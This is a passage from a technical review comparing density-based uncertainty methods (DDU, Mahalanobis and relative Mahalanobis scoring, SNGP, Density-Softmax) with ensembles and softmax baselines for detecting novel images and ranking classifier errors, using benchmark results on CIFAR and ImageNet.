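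Mucsányi and colleagues measured ambiguity directly by calculating how much several annotators disagreed on the label of each ImageNet image. Almost all the methods had a rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.46 with this disagreement, but Mahalanobis scoring had practically none. Mahalanobis scores also had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the plain softmax network's scores, so these two scores come much closer to separating novelty from ambiguity than the two parts of an ensemble's entropy do.

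Mucsányi and colleagues recommend combining methods in this way and note the similarity to DDU. Their results support the idea behind DDU, even though DDU's own density was the worst of the novelty scores. The support is limited because some of Mahalanobis scoring's independence may come from its having been trained to recognize corruption.

### Ranking errors as corruption increases

Mucsányi and colleagues used DDU's density only for novelty detection in their benchmark. Mukhoti and colleagues had not proposed a single score for a prediction's total uncertainty, and adding density to softmax entropy works badly because the density term is usually far larger. For every other task, including error ranking, the benchmark used whichever general score worked best for DDU, such as softmax entropy or the highest class probability. DDU's error-ranking results therefore reflect its softmax output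 and provide no evidence about how well density detects errors.

Mahalanobis scoring provides indirect evidence. It ranked errors poorly on clean images and at every severity of corruption. It improved when the researchers mixed clean and corrupted images, because it can detect corrupted images, which the network gets wrong more often. On CIFAR-10, DUQ also ranked errors worse than the plain network did. Both results agree with what Postels and colleagues found for density methods.

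PostNet (Posterior Network), the predecessor of NatPN, is a partial exception. It learns a feature density together with the classifier and uses it to decide how much evidence supports each class. EDL (Evidential Deep Learning) learns the amount of evidence without a density. Both ranked errors considerably better than the plain network on ImageNet, but they were less accurate, and their advantage disappeared when Mucsányi and colleagues required all the methods to have similar accuracy. Most of the other methods were within 0.014 of the plain network's AUROC on clean images, so they offer little benefit if the only goal is to find errors.

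As corruption on ImageNet increased to severity five, accuracy fell below 25%, but the error AUROC stayed almost constant. Mucsányi and colleagues show the curves for MC dropout and report the same pattern for every method except Mahalanobis scoring. This is better than the CIFAR-10-C results, but a constant AUROC does not keep a system safe. Suppose a cut-off accepts 90% of the correct predictions and 30% of the wrong ones. If the classifier is 80% accurate, about 92% of the accepted predictions are correct. If accuracy drops to 25% and the cut-off still accepts the same shares, only half of the accepted predictions are correct.

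To compare the declines in error ranking (measured by AUROC) and accuracy, the researchers rescaled each measure so that random guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. For example, an AUROC of 0.85 becomes 0.70, and an accuracy of 55% with ten classes becomes 0.50. On this scale, error ranking and accuracy fell together on CIFAR-10, while on ImageNet only accuracy fell steeply.

Calibration followed a similar pattern at severity one, the mildest corruption and the only corrupted level in the main comparison. On ImageNet, calibration error stayed about the same for most methods, including SNGP, and fell for EDL and the shallow ensemble. On CIFAR-10, it grew significantly for the shallow ensemble and the plain network. In the earlier version of the benchmark, SNGP had one of the lowest calibration errors on clean CIFAR-10 images, but at severity one its error rose from 0.005 to 0.084, no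 better than the plain network's, despite its distance-based variance. The researchers wrote SNGP from scratch three times and got the same result.

Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that the ImageNet networks hold up better because their training photographs cover a wide range of scenes. This is plausible, but pretraining or architecture could also account for some of the difference. The ImageNet networks were pretrained ResNet-50s, while the CIFAR-10 networks were Wide-ResNets trained from scratch.

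### Whether rankings on CIFAR-10 carry over

The researchers also compared how the methods ranked on the two datasets, using thirteen measures. The rank correlation between the two rankings was below 0.5 on nine of them. The best method also differed on nine of the thirteen. The table shows six of the correlations.

| Measure | Rank correlation between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.610 |
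| Error ranking, rAULC | 0.575 |
| Error ranking, AUROC | 0.515 |
| Detecting corrupted images, AUROC | 0.368 |
| Accuracy | 0.220 |
| Agreement with human uncertainty | 0.084 |

Low correlations can exaggerate the problem, because small random differences change the order of the methods when most of their scores are nearly equal. On error ranking, many of the gaps were tiny. The novelty figure is harder to dismiss, because the methods differed greatly in how well they detected corruption on ImageNet. The correlations also depend on which methods are compared. The earlier version included fewer methods, and its correlation for novelty was −0.289, so methods that did well on one dataset tended to do badly on the other.

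The shallow ensemble shows such a reversal. In the earlier version, it ranked ninth of twelve at detecting corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but in the final version it was the best of the distribution-based methods on ImageNet. Mahalanobis scoring ranked first in the earlier CIFAR-10 comparison, followed by the deep ensemble, the Gaussian-process layer and SNGP. The plain network was sixth and DUQ last. That comparison did not include DDU. In the final version, Mahalanobis scoring was again by far the best at detecting corrupted CIFAR-10 images, so DDU trailed it on the small dataset too.

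Most of the favourable evidence for DDU comes from novelty detection with CIFAR-trained networks. Given the correlation of 0.368, that evidence is a weak basis for expecting the same results on ImageNet. The evidence that density ranks errors poorly also comes mainly from small datasets. It may transfer somewhat better, because the correlations for error ranking are higher, but the benchmark did not test how well DDU's density ranks errors at either scale.

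### Larger pretrained models

New systems no longer typically use a ResNet-50. Many developers start from a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. Müller and Hein (2024) analysed a large pool of these models, pretrained and fine-tuned in different ways, in *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*. At ImageNet scale, the type of pretraining strongly affected how well novelty detection worked overall and which detection methods worked well. The 2024 benchmark started all its ImageNet networks from one checkpoint, so its ranking of methods could change with a different checkpoint, even on the same dataset.

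*Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives feature density a different role in CLIP, a model that links images to text and classifies an image by comparing its features with those of a written description of each class. Like DDU, the method fits one Gaussian per class to the image features, but all the classes share a covariance matrix. It uses the Gaussians to compute the negative log density, which measures how unusual the image is, and the entropy of the implied class probabilities, which measures how ambiguous it is. A small network uses both numbers to rescale and shift the image features, and a second one estimates the risk of error from the result.

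Density is thus one input to a trained error predictor, which can learn how much weight to give it. To illustrate the need for this, Zhou and colleagues show that an existing error predictor worked on photographs of lynxes but gave cartoon lynxes high uncertainty whether or not CLIP recognized them. A pure density score would probably have the same weakness, since a cartoon is unusual either way.

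Their method also keeps updating the Gaussians with unlabelled images during use. After enough cartoons, the density of cartoons rises. That may help the system single out errors, but it would also weaken any warning that the inputs have changed. Zhou and colleagues report that their method consistently outperforms existing ones, including under distribution shift. They left out deep ensembles because of the computation required and did not compare against DDU, so the results don't show whether density matches an ensemble on models of this kind.

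## Testing on new classes that resemble the old ones

The ImageNet benchmark used corrupted photographs of familiar classes. A near-OOD test instead uses clean pictures of new classes that resemble the training classes. For example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 might be shown the pickup trucks in CIFAR-100.

Such images are harder to detect than house numbers because they share most of their features with familiar ones. A pickup has wheels and windows and usually stands on a road, like a truck. A Gaussian score adds up the differences over all directions in feature space, whether or not they have anything to do with class. Along the directions in which the features vary independently, the squared Mahalanobis distance of an image from a class mean is

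MD = Σ l²/λ, summed over the directions,

where l is the image's offset from the mean in one direction and λ is the variance of the training features in that direction. Dividing by λ puts all directions on the same scale, so a direction that records the lighting counts as much as one that separates trucks from cars.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, measured this effect with a Wide-ResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-100, using CIFAR-10 as the foreign set. On average, the foreign images were clearly further from the class means than the familiar ones only in the 120 directions with the largest variance. In the other 520 or so directions, familiar and foreign images were equally far from the means. Those directions still made up a large part of the total distance, and the AUROC was only 75.0.

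### DDU's own near-OOD results

Mukhoti and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as the foreign set to test networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the novelty AUROC, multiplied by 100, for four architectures.

| Method | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-110 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 89.39 | 88.91 | 88.70 | 87.55 |
| DUQ | 85.92 | 83.87 | 86.17 | 87.38 |
| SNGP | 91.13 | 89.32 | 89.23 | 88.86 |
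| DDU | 91.34 | 89.98 | 90.08 | 90.84 |
| Five-network ensemble, predictive entropy | 92.13 | 89.87 | 90.23 | 90.65 |
| Five-network ensemble, mutual information | 91.33 | 89.76 | 89.69 | 90.71 |

DDU is within a point of the ensemble's better score on every architecture, so the claim of parity holds in these tests. But the ensemble itself gains little on CIFAR-100. With the Wide-ResNet, it is less than three points ahead of softmax entropy. DDU is two points ahead, compared with about three and a half on SVHN. The difference between the datasets is larger in terms of ranking mistakes, since DDU misorders about 62% fewer pairs than softmax entropy on SVHN but only 18% fewer on CIFAR-100.

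Part of the two points comes from the training. Mukhoti and colleagues also computed softmax entropy on the spectrally normalized network that DDU uses, and it scored 90.02, so the density accounts for the remaining 1.3 points. Spectral normalization improved the density's score only slightly, from 90.94 without it.

Spectral normalization seemed to matter more when they trained the Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-100 and tested it on new images from Tiny-ImageNet, which contains many similar kinds of object. Without spectral normalization, density scored 78.1, below the same network's softmax entropy at 81.5. With it, density rose to 83.1 and entropy to 82.6. This is the clearest sign in their results that spectral normalization helps with similar classes, but some of density's five-point gain may depend on how the code repaired the covariance matrices for CIFAR-100.

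On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, Mukhoti and colleagues scored 91.3 with separate covariance matrices and 82.9 with a single shared one. Ren and colleagues also used a shared matrix on a Wide-ResNet-28-10 for this pair, and scored 88.5. The two softmax baselines were almost the same, so the networks were probably of similar quality. The advantage of separate matrices may therefore be closer to three points than to eight, though the training differed.

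### How far to trust the independent figures

In an independent study, Postels and colleagues got very different results on the same test. Their DDU scored 0.638 and their ten-network ensemble 0.758. Their MC dropout (0.820) and SNGP (0.861) both beat the ensemble.

We cannot tell from these figures whether DDU matches an ensemble. The rebuilt DDU had low accuracy and had already failed on house numbers, and its near-OOD score is 26 points below the original ResNet-50 result. The standard deviation over five runs was only 0.004, so variation between training runs does not explain the gap. The rebuilt ensemble's score is also suspicious, because it is 14 points below the original here but was within a point of it on house numbers. Only SNGP is close to its original score, about three points below.

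The order also changes when the datasets are swapped. With CIFAR-100 as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the foreign set, DDU scored 0.764, the ensemble 0.756 and SNGP 0.686. DDU's lead over the ensemble is well within its standard deviation of 0.019. All three scores are below the 0.801 that Ren and colleagues obtained on this pair using the highest softmax probability of a single Wide-ResNet, which suggests that weak training lowered the scores of all three methods.

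The study's comparison of DCU with DDU is still useful. DCU, the density method that pretrains its network on altered pictures, scored 0.921 with CIFAR-10 as the training set, the best result of all. Better features may explain its lead over DDU, but a fault in the DDU copy would also widen the gap, and DCU had no advantage when the datasets were swapped.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren and colleagues proposed to cancel the directions that all classes share. Their relative Mahalanobis distance takes four steps:

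1. Compute the image's squared distance to each class, MD_k, as in ordinary Mahalanobis scoring.
2. Fit one more Gaussian to all the training features together, ignoring the labels, and compute the squared distance to it, MD_0.
3. Subtract: RMD_k = MD_k − MD_0.
4. Take the smallest RMD_k over the classes. A high value means that the image is probably novel.

An example with two features shows why the subtraction helps. Suppose the first feature has a mean of −2 for cars and 2 for trucks. The second measures background brightness and has a mean of 0 for both. Within each class, the features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. If the classes are equally common, the Gaussian for all images has a mean of (0, 0). Its variance is 1 for brightness but 5 for the first feature, because the gap between the class means adds 4.

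| Image | Features | Distance to nearest class | Distance to all-image Gaussian | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truck | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Truck on a very bright background | (2, 4) | 16 | 16.8 | −0.8 |
| Pickup, a new class | (0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Bus, a new class | (5, 0) | 9 | 5 | 4 |

Ordinary Mahalanobis scoring ranks the brightly lit truck as the most novel of the four. The truck's brightness adds 16 to both terms of the relative distance and cancels out, so both new classes rank above both trucks.

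In a real network, hundreds of small, ordinary deviations add up to the same effect as a rare large one, such as a truck four standard deviations too bright. Ren and colleagues simulated this with 1,024 features, only one of which separated the classes. The new points lay eight standard deviations from the nearest class in that feature, which adds 64 to the squared distance. The sum over the other 1,023 features varies from point to point with a standard deviation of about 45, which hides much of the difference. Ordinary Mahalanobis scoring had an AUROC of 83.1, while the relative version separated the points perfectly.

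The subtraction also prevents the relative distance from detecting anything that is unusual only in the shared directions. In the example, a truck with a brightness of 10 would still score −0.8. The relative distance amounts to a likelihood ratio between the best-fitting class and the all-image Gaussian. The all-image Gaussian thus stands in for the term that Li and colleagues found missing from density scores, the probability of the input if it comes from elsewhere. This assumes that foreign images look like a blurred mixture of the training classes, which is reasonable for a pickup but much less so for a house number.

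### The gains in the 2021 experiments

The table shows Ren and colleagues' AUROCs for the two CIFAR pairs. The vision transformer was pretrained on a large image collection, and without fine-tuning it has no softmax output for the CIFAR classes.

| Network | Training set and foreign set | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Highest softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, no pretraining | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 74.9 | 81.0 | 80.1 |
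| Wide-ResNet, no pretraining | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 89.3 |
| Vision transformer, not fine-tuned | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 67.2 | 79.9 | – |
| Vision transformer, not fine-tuned | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 84.9 | 89.7 | – |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 94.4 | 93.1 | 92.3 |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 99.5 |

With the Wide-ResNet, the subtraction improves on ordinary Mahalanobis scoring by up to six points, but it beats the softmax baseline by less than one, which is not a clear improvement. The gain over Mahalanobis scoring is larger with pretrained features, which describe many things unrelated to the CIFAR classes, and it disappears after fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the irrelevant directions, which would leave the subtraction little to cancel. For BiT, another pretrained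 network, the CIFAR-100 scores before and after fine-tuning are identical to two decimals, probably because of a copying error.

Relative Mahalanobis scoring also did better in a test on bacterial DNA. As a network learned to tell ten classes of bacteria apart, its accuracy kept rising, but the AUROC of ordinary Mahalanobis scoring on 60 new classes fell from 66.2 to 53.1. The relative version's AUROC improved along with accuracy and ended at 69.0. Training longer to match a published accuracy could therefore make ordinary scoring worse at detecting new classes.

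Two further checks support the explanation. Keeping only the 76 directions with the largest variance raised the ordinary score on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 to 79.7, nearly as high as the relative one, but choosing 76 required the foreign images. The all-image Gaussian on its own scored 52.9, close to chance, so subtracting it discarded almost nothing useful. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, that Gaussian scored 83.8, which may be why the subtraction gained only about a point there.

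Ren and colleagues tried the subtraction with normalizing flows, a more flexible kind of density model, and the AUROC on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 rose from 76.1 to 78.3. That was still lower than the result for simple Gaussians with the subtraction. They did not apply the subtraction to separate class matrices like DDU's.

### Feature length and normalization

More recent tests use larger images and stronger networks. Version 1.5 of OpenOOD, a suite of novelty-detection benchmarks, includes NINCO and SSB-hard as near-OOD sets for ImageNet. NINCO excludes images that actually show ImageNet classes, whereas most of the other sets mistakenly include some. Results on these benchmarks are often given as the false-positive rate (FPR), which is the percentage of foreign images the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images, so a lower FPR is better.

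Mahalanobis scoring gives erratic results on NINCO. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compares two transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. A SwinV2 had an FPR of 58.2%, while a plain vision transformer, though less accurate, had 31.3%. Müller and Hein traced the difference to the length of the feature vectors. If the features followed the fitted Gaussians, vectors of the same class would have nearly the same length, because random deviations average out in a thousand dimensions. In the SwinV2, lengths varied widely within and between classes. Images with short vectors got small distances, so they were classed as familiar even when they were not. This could happen even with plain black images, because they barely activate the network.

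The remedy is to divide every feature vector, including those of the test images, by its length, so that only its direction counts. This is done before fitting the means and the covariance matrix. For the SwinV2, normalization cut the FPR on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%, the same as the other transformer's original figure. It also brought the classes' variances closer together, so a single shared matrix fitted them better. Across 44 ImageNet models, it lowered the FPR on NINCO by an average of 10.9 points for ordinary Mahalanobis scoring and 6.0 for the relative version.

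Normalization does not help every network. With a ResNet-50, it raised the average FPR over five foreign sets, three of them not near-OOD, from 49.5% to 52.0%. The relative distance had an FPR of 62.5%, though all three methods beat the highest softmax probability, at 72.0%. DDU's main ImageNet tests use a ResNet-50, so neither improvement will necessarily carry over to DDU. However, Müller and Hein cite smaller-scale work by Haas and colleagues in which normalizing features during both training and testing improved results on DDU's own benchmark.

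SSB-hard remains difficult. With the SwinV2, normalized Mahalanobis scoring had an FPR of 62.0%, hardly better than the 63.8% for the highest softmax probability. The energy score, which is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, reached 47.8% and takes almost no computation. Results also depend on the choice of foreign images. The lowest FPR on NINCO was 18.4%, with the large convolutional network ConvNeXtV2, while the lowest on Fi-ImageNet-1k was more than three times as high.

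Researchers are still improving the Gaussian score. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance matrix, which raised the average AUROC from 68.8 to 79.8 on OpenOOD's near-OOD sets with a ResNet-18. The adjustment also improved the relative distance. *MahaVar* (2026) starts from normalized features and uses the distances to all the classes. A familiar image tends to be much closer to one class than to the rest, and the smallest distance alone doesn't show this.

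### Better densities or better features

A low FPR on a modern network may be due to the score or to the features it uses. Müller and Hein tested ConvNeXt-B, an earlier convolutional network of the same family, with and without pretraining on ImageNet-21k, so their results can be used to roughly separate the two effects. The table gives the FPR on NINCO in per cent.

| Score | ImageNet only | With ImageNet-21k pretraining |
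|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 64.1 | 46.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 64.6 | 48.7 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 59.5 | 40.2 |
| Mahalanobis, normalized | 50.5 | 28.8 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalized | 49.7 | 32.5 |

Pretraining lowers the FPR by 16 to 22 points, depending on the score. Normalizing the features for ordinary Mahalanobis scoring lowers it by 14 points without pretraining and 20 with it, so the two gains are similar in size and largely additive. The plain Gaussian score is no better than the softmax with or without pretraining, so the 16 points it gains from pretraining are not evidence that modeling density helps. The normalized score beats the softmax on the same networks by 14 points without pretraining and 17 with it, and this gain does come from a better density.

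The relative benefit of pretraining and normalization differs between architectures. For the newer ConvNeXtV2-B, pretraining lowered the FPR of the two ordinary Mahalanobis scores by 22 to 29 points, and normalization lowered it by 8 to 14. Pretraining may also make the test easier for reasons mostly unrelated to feature quality. The larger collection has about 21,000 classes and probably includes some of the supposedly new ones, so the network may already have learned to tell them apart from the old ones.

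These results favour class Gaussians more than the CIFAR tests did, but they do not test DDU, because the successful scores use a shared covariance matrix and DDU does not. According to Müller and Hein, attempts to use fuller Gaussian mixtures as add-on detectors at ImageNet scale have so far failed. Their comparison also includes no ensembles, so it shows that a good Gaussian score can beat a single network's softmax on similar new classes, but it does not show whether that score can match an ensemble.

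## Why the advantage shrinks under gradual shift

DDU's density did about as well as an ensemble at detecting house numbers, but in the independent test on gradually corrupted images it was worse than softmax entropy at ranking errors. Researchers have offered several mutually compatible explanations, but the published results support some much better than others.

### What a perfect novelty detector can achieve

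Density measures how unfamiliar an image is, but an error score should measure how likely the classifier is to be wrong. A short calculation shows how well density can serve as an error score.

Take a test set with equal numbers of clean and shifted images. The classifier's error rate is e₀ on the clean images and e₁ on the shifted ones. A perfect novelty detector scores every shifted image above every clean one. Suppose that its scores carry no other information, so the order within each group is random. The error AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen error scores above a randomly chosen correct prediction. Two probabilities determine it:

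- The error comes from a shifted image with probability a = e₁/(e₀ + e₁).
- The correct prediction comes from a clean image with probability b = (1 − e₀)/(2 − e₀ − e₁).

If the error is shifted and the correct prediction is clean, the detector always orders the pair correctly. If both come from the same group, it does so half the time. If the error is clean and the correct prediction is shifted, it never does. Therefore

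AUROC = ab + ½[a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b] = ½(a + b).

Real detectors are imperfect. If a detector has a novelty AUROC of A and its scores are unrelated to correctness within each group, the same reasoning gives an error AUROC of ½ + (A − ½)(a + b − 1). The table shows both cases for a classifier that is wrong on 5% of clean images.

| Error rate on shifted images | Perfect detector | Detector with a novelty AUROC of 0.80 |
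|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.79 |

The last row describes images from new classes, which the classifier always gets wrong, so detecting novelty is almost the same task as detecting errors. Under mild corruption, the classifier still labels most shifted images correctly, so even a perfect shift detector would mostly flag images that the classifier gets right. Mild corruption also changes the features least, which makes the shift hardest to detect.

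A density score could do better than this if it also fell steadily with severity. Suppose the error rate is 4% on clean images and 11%, 16%, 21%, 28% and 42% at the five severity levels. A score that gave only each image's exact severity would have an error AUROC of 0.71 on the pooled images. In the test by Postels and colleagues, DDU scored 0.673 on CIFAR-10-C and softmax entropy scored 0.782. Their networks had different error rates from these, so the comparison is rough, but DDU's score is about what one would expect from a measure of corruption alone.

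Other results fit this explanation. Kotelevskii and colleagues found that DDU beat an ensemble at separating house numbers from rotated digits but lost to it at ranking errors on the rotated digits. In the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, Mahalanobis scoring ranked errors poorly at every fixed severity but improved when clean and corrupted images were mixed, as the formula predicts.

However, two results need another explanation. On CARLA-C, DDU's error AUROC was 0.467. A detector that responds only to darkness would score above 0.5 as long as the classifier makes more errors in the dark, so either something else in the features distorted the density estimates or the implementation of DDU was faulty. DDU also came last at detecting corrupted ImageNet photographs. That test counted the corrupted images as positives, so the difference between novelty and errors cannot have lowered the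 score. Badly estimated covariance matrices or features that hardly react to mild corruption could have lowered it.

### Harmless changes in the features

Postels and colleagues accept that an image's position in feature space carries some information about whether the model's prediction is correct. They object that the features also contain information unrelated to correctness, and density does not separate the two.

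In a Wide-ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the last layer turns 640 features into ten logits, and the softmax depends only on the differences between the logits. At most nine directions in feature space can therefore affect the class probabilities. If an image's features change only along the other 631, its prediction and softmax entropy stay the same, but its density will change. If brightening a photograph of a ship moves its features mainly along those directions, density falls while the classifier remains just as likely to be right.

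Movement in those directions can be a useful warning that the feature extractor is processing an unfamiliar kind of image, on which it may make more mistakes. But density gives the same warning when the change is harmless.

The amount of irrelevant detail in the features does not determine how well density ranks errors. MIR deliberately keeps more of that detail by training its network to reconstruct the input, yet its error AUROC on CIFAR-10-C was 0.79, far above DDU's and close to that of softmax entropy. On rotated digits, its error ranking improved almost without exception as the reconstruction penalty increased, with a rank correlation of 0.96. It may matter more whether the corruption changes the irrelevant details by more than they usually vary in the training set. MIR still fell behind softmax entropy on CIFAR-100-C (0.726 against 0.762), so density's weakness there was not limited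 to DDU.

### The objective mismatch

Mukhoti and colleagues proved a result that is easy to mistake for an explanation of DDU's poor error ranking. It concerns mixtures with one Gaussian per class and uses two losses. H(Y|Z) is the average loss on the labels given the features, and good class probabilities make it small. H(Z) is the average loss on the features themselves, and a good density makes it small. Fitting a Gaussian to each labelled class, as DDU does, minimizes their sum:

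H(Y, Z) = H(Y|Z) + H(Z).

At the minimum, the slope of the sum is zero, so the slopes of its two parts are equal and opposite. Unless both slopes are zero, a small adjustment that improves the class probabilities makes the density worse, and vice versa. So one mixture can be optimal for both only in special cases, such as when the features of different classes are perfectly separated. Ambiguous images and wrong labels make such separation unlikely in real data.

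Their artificial dataset with 4% wrong labels shows the size of the trade-off between predicting the labels and modeling the features. A mixture fitted only to predict the labels had a label loss of 0.179 and a feature loss of 5.30. Fitting one Gaussian per class raised the label loss to 0.217 but cut the feature loss to 4.76, close to the 4.71 of a mixture fitted only to the features. On CIFAR-10 with a spectrally normalized Wide-ResNet, the Gaussians were almost as accurate as the softmax layer (95.88% against 95.97%), but their calibration error without temperature scaling was nearly twice as high (4.12% against 2.23%).

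This is a good reason for DDU to keep its softmax layer. But the independent tests scored DDU by its density, not by the class probabilities implied by the Gaussians, so the mismatch cannot account for much of the result. Even a density that fits perfectly can rank errors badly. Suppose there are two equally common classes and a single feature, which is normally distributed with variance 1 and has mean −2 in one class and 2 in the other. At 0, the density is 0.054 and the two classes are equally likely. At 4, the density is only 0.027, although the image almost certainly belongs to the second class. A density score therefore ranks the prediction at 4 as riskier than the one at 0, while the class probabilities computed from the same two Gaussians rank them correctly.

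### Fixed weights

A further argument from Postels and colleagues concerns the network's weights. The features of an image depend on the weights θ as well as on the image, and a limited training set leaves many values of θ plausible. A full account of the feature distribution would average over both:

p(z) = ∫ [∫ p(z|x, θ) p(x) dx] q(θ) dθ,

where q(θ) describes the plausible weights. Deterministic methods compute only the inner integral, for one value of θ. They represent how the images vary, which may be enough to detect foreign ones, but they leave out how much another equally good network would disagree. On this view they underestimate the uncertainty of their predictions.

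Uncertainty about the weights can explain at most part of the ensemble's advantage over DDU, because softmax entropy also comes from one network with fixed weights and still ranked errors better than DDU did. On CIFAR-10-C, the ensemble's error AUROC was 0.177 higher than DDU's. Softmax entropy's was 0.109 higher than DDU's, and weight uncertainty cannot explain that difference. It is a plausible reason for the remaining 0.068 between the ensemble and softmax entropy.

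SNGP's feature extractor has fixed weights, but its Laplace approximation treats the weights of the output layer as uncertain, so its good result on CIFAR-10-C gives the argument some support. The driving scenes in CARLA-C give the argument less support, because MC dropout, which in effect varies the weights, had an error AUROC of 0.843 there, slightly below the 0.854 of softmax entropy.

### Euclidean distance between images

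Spectral normalization ties distances between features to Euclidean distances between images, which may be a poor measure of how much an image's content has changed. A CIFAR image has 3,072 colour values. Raising all of them by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 slightly brightens a picture of a cat. This moves the image exactly as far as changing every value in one eight-by-eight-pixel patch by 0.4, which could erase the cat's face.

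Postels and colleagues suggest this is why stronger regularization did not reliably improve the distance-based methods. In their test on rotated digits, the rank correlation between the regularization setting and error ranking was −0.43 for DDU and 0.61 for SNGP, so the same setting appeared to have opposite effects in the two methods.

SNGP also uses spectral normalization and measures Euclidean distance between features, so a poor choice of distance cannot by itself explain why DDU did so much worse. It better explains why spectral normalization contributed so little to detecting house numbers in the original experiments.

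### Why SNGP holds up better

Postels and colleagues judged only one deterministic method in their study, SNGP, to be consistently better than softmax entropy. They point out that it was also the only one that took its uncertainty from its predictive distribution. SNGP uses distance to adjust the evidence for each class, while DDU replaces that evidence with a density score.

In an example with two classes, a brightened image of a ship lies far from the training data, so SNGP gives it a variance of 10, but its logits differ by 8. SNGP divides this gap by about 2.2, which lowers the probability of "ship" from more than 99.9% to 97%. A second image lies close to the training data and has almost no variance, but it is ambiguous. Its logits differ by only 1, so its more likely class gets a probability of 73%. SNGP therefore ranks the ambiguous image as riskier than the ship, which is the reverse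 of the ranking by density.

The reported SNGP score was the Dempster-Shafer metric, which measures the total evidence in the logits instead of the spread of the probabilities. This metric still depends on the classifier's output, so the main point holds. But the evidence for SNGP is mixed. SNGP had no advantage over softmax entropy on CARLA-C, and in an earlier version of the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues, it was no better calibrated than a plain network on mildly corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

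### Density as a first filter

In DDU, Mukhoti and colleagues use density only to filter out unfamiliar images, with a cut-off that about 99% of the training images pass. They then use softmax entropy to assess the remaining images. They never proposed density as an error detector, so an error AUROC for density alone tests only one part of DDU, on a task they gave partly to softmax entropy.

The defence is fair, but it does not remove the problem under gradual shift. Treating predictions for low-density images as untrustworthy implies that they are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a classifier labels 760 of 1,000 foggy photographs correctly, and the filter rejects 600 of the 1,000 without regard to correctness. It discards about 456 correct predictions, and accuracy on the 400 images that pass is still about 76%. Softmax entropy can rank those 400, but it could have ranked all 1,000 without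 the filter. If the rejected images had been house numbers, every prediction for them would have been wrong, and the same filter would have been useful.

A better way to use the two scores would be to let low density reduce confidence without discarding the prediction. Several groups have built methods that do this.

### Multiplying the logits by density

*Density-Softmax* (Bui and Liu, 2023) rescales the density to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies all the logits by it before applying the softmax. A density of 1 leaves the prediction unchanged, and a density near 0 makes all classes almost equally probable. If there are only two classes and their logits differ by 4, the more likely class gets a probability of 98% at a density of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 60% at 0.1.

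The network first learns to classify with a gradient penalty that limits how fast its features can change. A normalizing flow then learns the density of the frozen features. Finally, the last layer is retrained with the density included, so it can adapt to the rescaled logits. The table gives the resulting calibration errors as fractions. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of newly collected photographs of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

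| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.023 | 0.153 | 0.064 | 0.239 | 0.103 |
| DDU, no temperature scaling | 0.024 | 0.153 | 0.063 | 0.240 | – |
| SNGP | 0.007 | 0.078 | 0.064 | 0.092 | 0.045 |
| Four-network ensemble | 0.010 | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.138 | 0.047 |
| Density-Softmax | 0.010 | 0.060 | 0.016 | 0.089 | 0.042 |

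DDU has almost the same calibration error as the ordinary softmax because it doesn't use density to adjust its probabilities. Temperature scaling, which is part of the original DDU, would probably have lowered this error. A single network that does use density to adjust its probabilities is better calibrated than the ensemble on all four shifted sets.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from density. Density-Softmax was also more accurate than the ordinary network on CIFAR-10-C (79.2% against 76.1%), and the gradient penalty seems largely responsible. Without the penalty, accuracy under the heaviest defocus blur fell from 91.2% to 78.6%. Removing the density raised the calibration error from 0.01 to 0.03, but Bui and Liu report that comparison only for clean CIFAR-10 images. On clean CIFAR-100 images, Density-Softmax had a calibration error of 0.038, worse than the ensemble's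 0.021.

Because the method relies on density, it also has difficulty with harmless changes. Bui and Liu argue that it improves calibration when the ordinary softmax is overconfident at every level of confidence, but this holds only if the correction is not too large. If a network's accuracy on a set of images is 76% and its confidence is 90%, lowering the confidence to 50% increases the gap between them from 14 points to 26. They acknowledge that the result depends on the density model, which may not capture the complexity of real data.

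### A separate temperature for each image

A trained network can also get a density correction afterwards. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, divide each image's logits by its own temperature,

S(x) = w₀ + Σ w_l s_l, summed over selected layers l,

where s_l is the distance from the image's features in layer l to their k-th nearest neighbour among the training images. The weights w_l cannot be negative, so a greater distance never increases confidence. The researchers fit them on held-out clean images, and an existing calibration method can then adjust the result further. The fitting gives most of the weight to a few layers, so it can largely ignore layers whose distances do not help.

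The next table shows calibration error in per cent, averaged over clean images and all five severities of 18 corruptions.

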